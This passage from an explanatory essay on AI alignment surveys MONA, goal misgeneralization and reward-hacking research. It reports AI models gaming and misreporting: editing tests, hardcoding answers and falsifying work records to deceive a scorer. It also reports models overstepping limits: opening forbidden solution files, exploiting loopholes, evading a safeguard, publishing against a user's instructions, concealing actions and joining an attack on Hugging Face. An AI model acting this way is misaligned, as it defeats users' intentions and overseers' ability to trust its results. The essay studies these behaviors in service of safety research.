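where r_I is the immediate reward in state s and r_A is an overseer's approval. The overseer gives approval according to how useful the action seems for the future, without seeing how things turn out. Any foresight that training rewards therefore has to make sense to the overseer.

In the causal graph, no path leads from the current action through later states to the quantity the agent maximizes, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that increases its reward several steps later, even one the overseer could never detect. It still has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, for example by misleading a person about the likely results of an action.

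Suppose the apricot agent has to fetch the picture in one step and hang it up in the next. Fetching it brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use for a picture won't approve of fetching it. But if the picture is already in the agent's hand, hanging it up brings the reward in a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent this. The agent still has a sensory goal, and MONA only limits how elaborate the deceptions encouraged by training can be.

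The developers tested MONA in three environments, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps.

In the first experiment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that should pass them. It earns reward for tests that are valid and correct, whether or not they cover the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had found a shortcut. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model scored lower in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

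In the second environment, the model reviews loan applications. It first summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicts the right answer 70% of the time and nationality always predicts it. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher by conveying nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's stayed about the same.

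When the researchers accidentally reversed a sign and rewarded the ordinary model for mentioning nationality, it still used tone instead, so escaping punishment was not its only reason for hiding nationality. *MONA three month later* suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third environment was Camera Dropbox, the grid in which an agent can block a camera and push extra boxes into a hole. Its main version has a 4 × 4 grid, two boxes and a limit of 50 steps. If delivering one box takes 5 steps and blocking the camera to deliver both takes 15, the intended plan earns a reward of 0.95 and the trick earns 1.85. In the released results, neural networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used the trick 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also retrained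 a network that had begun by always blocking the camera, so it changes which behavior training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick.

These are good results for a grid world, but the overseer had an unusual advantage because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already behaved correctly, delivering exactly one box. When they added noise to the approval, the agent often needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task, which made the trick more likely.

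### What an overseer may know

MONA's developers arrange ways of giving approval on a spectrum. At the safest end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of actions that would help. This is restrictive, so the developers expect it will often be better to approve of any action whose usefulness the overseer can understand. At the other end, the overseer watches what happens and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

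The problem returns when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan environment, the researchers tried giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and basing approval on the copy's decision. The summaries again carried hidden signs of nationality, because those signs influenced the decision. The researchers warn that even a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

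*MONA three month later* points out that chatbot training in which people rate single replies is already close to MONA. Unlike that training, MONA can also include some optimization against environment rewards over a limited number of steps.

The limit on planning rules out good strategies that nobody understands along with the bad ones. MONA's developers give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at the time and later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. MONA can still exceed human performance. If approval accurately measures how well an expert would do from the next state onward, the resulting agent does at least as well on average as the expert. However, the developers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

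They also do not guarantee that a MONA agent will avoid multi-step tricks. The agent could take the first step because that step happened to earn reward by itself, or because it acquired long-term aims from another part of its training. Single-step tricks also remain possible. In the programming environment, for example, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

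In an early follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, training simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to the camera trick. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. An agent that usually fails at its task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. It is still unclear whether an imperfect overseer can be informative enough to teach the task without also rewarding the trick.

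### An AI that doesn't model minds

A system that knew very little about people would have trouble manipulating them, whatever its incentives. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may model minds only with a limited class of models approved by its designers. The name refers to the behaviorists in psychology, who avoided discussing mental states. Such an AI could understand materials and machines without restriction. Yudkowsky thought this might be enough for some very important tasks, and that limiting how the AI models minds might prevent several problems at once. According to Arbital's summary, these include manipulation of the AI's users and models of people so detailed that they are themselves conscious.

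The restriction would also help with the pointing-finger problem, because an AI that can't represent what User2 believes can't easily adopt "User2 believes there is a strawberry" as its goal. But the AI would be worse at interpreting User2's ambiguous requests, and Yudkowsky expected that most of the other problems of building a safe task-directed AI would remain.

Here the designers set the boundary by limiting what the AI knows, but a system can exploit people without anything that looks like a model of a mind. The recommender in the earlier example needs only two averages for each type of item, clicks now and clicks later. A table of these averages doesn't represent beliefs or desires, but the system can use it to work out that polarizing items earn 1.2 and ordinary ones 1.0. A class of approved models that excluded this table would have to be very narrow, and the AI might then be unable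 to predict whether someone will walk into the path of its robot arm.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists a related problem called epistemic exclusion, building an AI that never learns, or aims to learn, what is inside a particular place, whatever else it finds out. A capable AI could often infer hidden facts from permitted ones, such as the contents of a locked room from delivery receipts. To prevent this, designers would have to restrict its inferences as well as its sensors.

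### Boundaries that exist already

The alignment researcher Andrew Critch looks for boundaries that already exist in the world, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a garden or a firewall around a computer network. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundary of a living system as an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside. Once you know the state of the boundary, learning about the inside gives you no more information about the outside, which is the mediation condition from the theory of natural latents. Critch's version is also *directed*, meaning that it distinguishes the parts of the boundary that let influence in, such as the senses, from the parts that let it out, such as the muscles.

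An AI could then have a rule against affecting the inside of a person except through proper channels, such as the senses. Surgery without consent would break this rule because it bypasses the senses, but a polarizing article would not, since it reaches the user through the eyes. The rule therefore protects the body better than it protects tastes or beliefs. To protect those, designers would need a further rule about what may pass through the senses.

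Someone also has to decide which boundaries count. Cells, family gardens and countries all have them, and a surgeon has to cut through many cell membranes to help a patient. Finding boundaries automatically is still speculative. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that an AI might infer them from causal relationships, but the only support it cites is one researcher's informal remark that this was possibly feasible.

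Movement makes the mathematics harder. If the variables describe fixed regions of space, the set of regions surrounding a grasshopper depends on whether it hops left or right. Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, argued that such approaches were doomed, but later marked the post as no longer endorsed and pointed readers to a comment on it. The definition may therefore still work for moving objects, but it does not yet give designers a procedure they could run on a robot's sensor data.

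### Guarantees about a limited model

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states a property that the system has to satisfy in that model.
- A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that it does, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

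The world model needs only enough detail for the specification, but where there is uncertainty, it should allow for more possible effects than will actually occur. For a robot carrying an apricot, the specification might be a limited environmental goal, such as keeping a vase intact. The model would then need the positions of the robot's arm and the vase, with a margin for error, but not the history of the apricot.

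The people who write the model and the specification draw the boundary, and anything they leave out can cross it. If a loose floorboard tips the vase over when the robot walks past, a proof about the robot's arm remains valid but doesn't protect the vase. Suppose the verifier shows that the vase has at least a 99.9% chance of surviving if the model is adequate, and the designers are 95% sure that it is. By their estimate, the vase's overall chance of surviving is then at least 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94.9%. A better proof could raise this bound by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so most of the remaining effort should go into the model.

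Recent work treats verifiable learned models mainly as a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic summary of their world model as they learn, so that a verifier can reason about the summary. It argues that this is feasible by citing separate results, including methods that measure how much accuracy a simplified model loses. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. Errors can enter through the observations, memory, planning or feedback, and later updates to the model can preserve them. A guarantee for the robot would therefore have to cover how it locates the vase and updates its model, as well as how it moves its arm.

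## What trained systems have learned to aim at

A system that did well in training may have learned to pursue the state of the world its designers wanted, a feature that usually accompanied that state, or the approval of whatever scored its attempts. To find out which, researchers have to put the trained system in a situation where these goals would lead to different behavior, because a proof about a robot's arm and a vase does not show which goal the robot's network acquired in training. Many experiments can distinguish two of these goals but not all three.

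### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them.

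In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy that moved and jumped to the right at random, which often ran into the coin on its way. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay to its left.

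This experiment separates the coin from the end of the level but not from the reward, since touching the coin produced the reward in every level. If the agent had turned back for the coin, the experiment could not have shown whether it was pursuing the coin or the reward. The agent pursued neither, which fits Turner's view that training on reward need not produce a system that seeks reward.

Langosco and colleagues also found that agents misgeneralized much less often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and that more random levels helped further. An agent that always runs to the end loses very little reward in the 2% condition. If it picks up 59% of the randomly placed coins on the way, it misses about 82 coins in 10,000 levels. Training was evidently sensitive to this small difference. That sensitivity helps when the reward tracks the coin, but a similar sensitivity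 could work against designers whose reward contains small, regular mistakes.

### Walls, keys and yellow lines

"Move right" is only one description of what the agent learned. It might have been heading for the wall that the coin had always been next to. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was not aiming for the wall.

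The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. Two parts of one trained system had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it hard to say what *the* goal of the system was.

More variety in training did not always help as quickly as it did in CoinRun. In another game, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze and went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. When researchers trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

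In a third game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and the agent learned to value them even though they were only a means to the reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

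A last maze experiment illustrates the task identification problem. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about lines or yellow things, and nothing in the training levels indicated which.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition that distinguishes a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. They take a path τ that the agent followed in the new situation and compare two probabilities:

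- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path for a system pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions.
- p_dev(τ) is its probability under a fixed policy with no particular goal, which they call a device, averaged over many such policies.

An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started from a new square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. It also cannot distinguish between two goals that predict the same path equally well, so researchers still need cases like the wall that the agent could walk through.

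### Learning two rewards at once

Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the CoinRun problem by having the agent learn more than one reward function. Their agent first learned from the usual training levels which situations bring reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, recording what it saw but receiving no information about reward. An algorithm compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end of the level.

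In one test, a "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two functions. In the other, a person looked at one typical image for each function and chose the right function, which gave the agent a single bit of information. That agent then practiced in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
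| Two reward functions, averaged | 65.42% |
| Two reward functions, person chooses | 71.70% |

This is a working example of a system that detects an ambiguity in its training data and requests clarification. The method improved performance, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of the levels. Some of the gain may come from extra practice in the new levels, which the ordinary agent did not get. The method is proprietary, and its developers tested it themselves on one game.

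The learned reward functions take images as input, so strictly speaking the agent has a sensory goal. This causes no problems in CoinRun, where a picture of a coin always means there is a coin. In the apricot problem, the algorithm could distinguish the fruit from a printed picture only if the new situations included cases where the two differ and the images showed the difference.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

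Working software normally passes its tests, much as the CoinRun coin was normally at the end of the level. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates passing the tests from doing what the user asked by making some of the tests wrong. For example, a user asks for a function that recognizes prime numbers, but one test requires the answer that 7 is not prime. The tasks are altered versions of short programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software projects from the benchmark SWE-bench. "One-off" tasks have a single changed expected answer, and "conflicting" tasks have an added test that contradicts an existing one.

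The instructions gave the written description priority over the tests, so a model that followed the instructions would always fail the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models changed the tests, which the instructions explicitly forbade. Others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from all other cases.

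The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the short problems. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, both passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under the two loosest prompts, one of which told them to pass all the tests. Under the strictest prompt, which told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Clearer instructions made much less difference on the larger SWE-bench projects, where GPT-5 passed 66% of the conflicting tasks under a looser prompt and 54% under a strict one.

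Letting the models ask for human help, which ended the attempt at once, worked better. GPT-5's rate on those tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This is hard to explain if the models were aiming for a passing result, because asking for help meant giving that up. They may have learned to keep submitting code until something was accepted, and to stop if they could. Claude Opus 4.1 changed its behavior much less when given the same option.

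A model could also satisfy a wrong test for honest reasons. Tests in real projects often contain details the description leaves out, so a model might treat the strange answer for 7 as an exception the user wants. That explanation doesn't fit a model that edits the test, since it isn't treating the test as evidence.

### Answers within reach

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) used 89 programming and system tasks that have a proper solution. They added a folder with the official solution and the tests to each task, and installed software that recorded whenever an agent opened these files. They ran five models with five different prompts.

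With no extra instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of its runs. A vague warning against solving the task in an unintended way lowered this to 15.9%, and a hint about an information leak lowered it to 5.7%. When told not to open solution or test files, it never did so in 89 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Part of the 34.5% probably reflects a reasonable belief that the files were available for use. Roth and colleagues placed a note in the folder that identified the contents as solutions and tests for checking the benchmark, but the note did not forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. Opening a file also doesn't mean that an agent used its contents. But the software could detect only the planted shortcuts, so agents may also have cheated in other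 ways.

Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior. It opened the files in 16.3% of runs even when the prompt told it not to read that folder, compared with 47.7% with no warning and 59.8% with the vague warning. With fewer than 90 runs per prompt, the increase between no warning and the vague warning could be due to chance. GLM-5.2, an open-source model, found a loophole in the same ban, reasoning that it prohibited reading the files but did not mention running them.

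Roth and colleagues also tested four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks the researchers took from *ImpossibleBench*, but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on the *ImpossibleBench* tasks. If each model had a fixed tendency to pursue a high score, the rankings would probably agree more closely. The models seem instead to have learned responses to particular kinds of situation.

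In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on new problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers did leak. The futile searches do look like a habit learned elsewhere, but they could also come from wanting to pass by any available route, since the models may not have known that searching couldn't succeed. Testing models after training cannot settle how they came to behave this way.

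### Hidden tests and honest mistakes

Another common method is to give a model some tests and keep others hidden. If its program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the model may have aimed at the visible tests. *SpecBench* (2026) applies this method to long programming projects. Nearly all the models it covers did very well on the visible tests and differed mainly on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was smaller in stronger models but remained in the strongest.

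The gap shows how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work, but not why. A weak programmer who is trying to write correct software will also pass some easy tests and fail harder ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore requires more than failure on hidden tests to count a solution as reward hacking. The code must copy specific values from the visible tests or return fixed answers designed to pass them.

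*Countdown-Code* also gives evidence about where the behavior comes from, because the researchers controlled the training. They trained small models to exploit the scoring in an artificial environment, then gave them more realistic programming tasks. Reward hacking on the new tasks increased in every model. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after reinforcement learning, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. Training on one kind of exploitable task can thus produce cheating on another. Outsiders generally can't check whether the same thing happened in large models, because developers don't publish enough about how they trained them.

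Cheating does not seem to depend much on the software through which a model acts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had another language model judge whether each run used them. GPT-5.4 cheated in 50.9% of its runs with its usual software and 58.0% with a different system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell instead, from 71.1% to 67.0%, and neither change was statistically significant. Runs that the judge labeled as cheating also did much worse on fresh data than on public data, but the judge had seen the fresh-data scores before deciding, which weakens this as confirmation of its labels.

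### Three estimates for one model

Ordinary tests of ability now often contain cheating that nobody planned, whereas researchers wrote the tampering into the data of the measurement tampering benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using strategies the task prohibits.

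How evaluators count cheating can change the estimate. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluators discard the four cheating runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. The model's estimated time horizon could therefore be shorter than these tasks, longer, or the same length.

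In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior is the same in both. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as failures may understate the model's abilities, since it might have succeeded at some of those tasks without cheating.

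These results show that models have scored well on tests without doing the intended task, but they are weaker evidence of what the models aim at. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. In many of the tasks, a system that aims for the answer also has the same reason to look for the hidden solution as one that aims for a passing result.

### Acting outside the task

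A system can also get the result its user asked for by doing things the user never allowed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model got around a restriction and published its results on a public site, although its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and evaded a safeguard that had blocked it.

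In the first case, the benchmark's public rules told participants to publish on that site, which conflicted with the user's narrower instruction. The user's instruction should have taken priority. The model could have been confused about this, but confusion doesn't explain why it then defeated a restriction on outside access. Earlier models in the same position had given up. OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, so a model's willingness to exceed its task may have gone unnoticed when it wasn't persistent enough to act on it.

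OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. A model might therefore exceed its task because it has lost track of a limit rather than decided to ignore it. Training the model to remember its instructions kept its behavior within bounds for longer. OpenAI paused access to the model after these incidents, then restored access with a system that monitors the whole run, because individual steps could look acceptable on their own.

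METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal its actions. The list leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior, which makes it more relevant to normal use. But it cannot show how common such behavior is, because METR selected 18 of the cases from its own tests for being interesting, and most of the others come from what companies chose to publish.

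Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for similar behavior in its tests of cybersecurity skills, which set limits on what a model may attack. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called their behavior wrong less than half the time. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules, but it also found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

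### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity benchmark joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and this interest was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts.

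The benchmark asked each agent to obtain a secret code by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The agents soon found another way to work out the codes. An agent whose only goal was to have the code could have stopped there. But the agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the records, and the codes alone would have earned full marks.

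This is stronger evidence than the programming studies provide that agents are interested in the scoring process. In those studies, passing the tests and satisfying the scorer were usually the same thing. Here the agents already had the result that normally accompanies success, and they kept working on what they thought the scorer would check. They imagined a scorer that looks at how a result came about as well as at the result, which is roughly what designers would build to reward the intended cause. Expecting such a scorer, the agents tried to falsify the evidence about the cause. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications, all of which looked like tests of the technique.

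However, some agents took risks that would probably ruin their own attempt in order to learn something about the scorer for the others, so maximizing their own scores does not fully explain their behavior. Of the 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack, 21 gave helping their peers as one of their reasons. A researcher at OpenAI said the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

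The figures on motives also need some caution. Wijk and colleagues used language models to read and classify most of the material, and did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The main reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers worried that its summaries might be too charitable to the agents.

### Mistake, habit or aim

Faulty tests partly explain several of these cases. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks in the Hugging Face case were impossible to complete in the intended way. In AISI's most serious case, a model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from outside during a task that a configuration error had made impossible. If a task has no proper solution, an agent can only fail, report the problem or cheat, so impossible tasks make cheating more common. But they don't explain why the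 agents cheated instead of reporting the problem. Models also cheat when a proper solution exists, as those tested by Roth and colleagues did when they opened the planted files.

Unclear instructions explain much of the cheating on short problems and in the planted folder, where better wording almost eliminated it in some models. They are a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack. The agents' instructions specified which weakness to use and warned that any other approach would fail, and many agents recognized that attacking the company was outside their task. Some had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued because it reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part.

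Some systems ignore instructions they have understood. This alone doesn't show what they are aiming at, because an agent could break a rule out of a learned habit of persisting, a desire to solve the problem, or an interest in its score. Some of the evidence for a learned habit comes from *Countdown-Code*, where training changed how often models cheated on new tasks. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concludes that the details of training matter a great deal.

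In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, while in *SpecBench* they had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. These results are compatible because the *SpecBench* gap includes honest mistakes, which become rarer as programming skill improves. A developer who looked only at that gap could mistake better programming for greater faithfulness to the task.

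A more direct test would adapt Yudkowsky's example of a visitor who hangs a picture of an apricot in front of the camera. Researchers could give a model a broken program whose tests someone else had already altered to always pass. A model that aims at a passing result would have nothing left to do, while one that aims at working software would repair the program and perhaps mention the tests. Because the model would not have to cheat to get a passing result, a learned reluctance to cheat could not hide the difference. Researchers would still have to make clear in the instructions that the user wanted a working program. Otherwise, a model that stopped at once might only have misunderstood its task.
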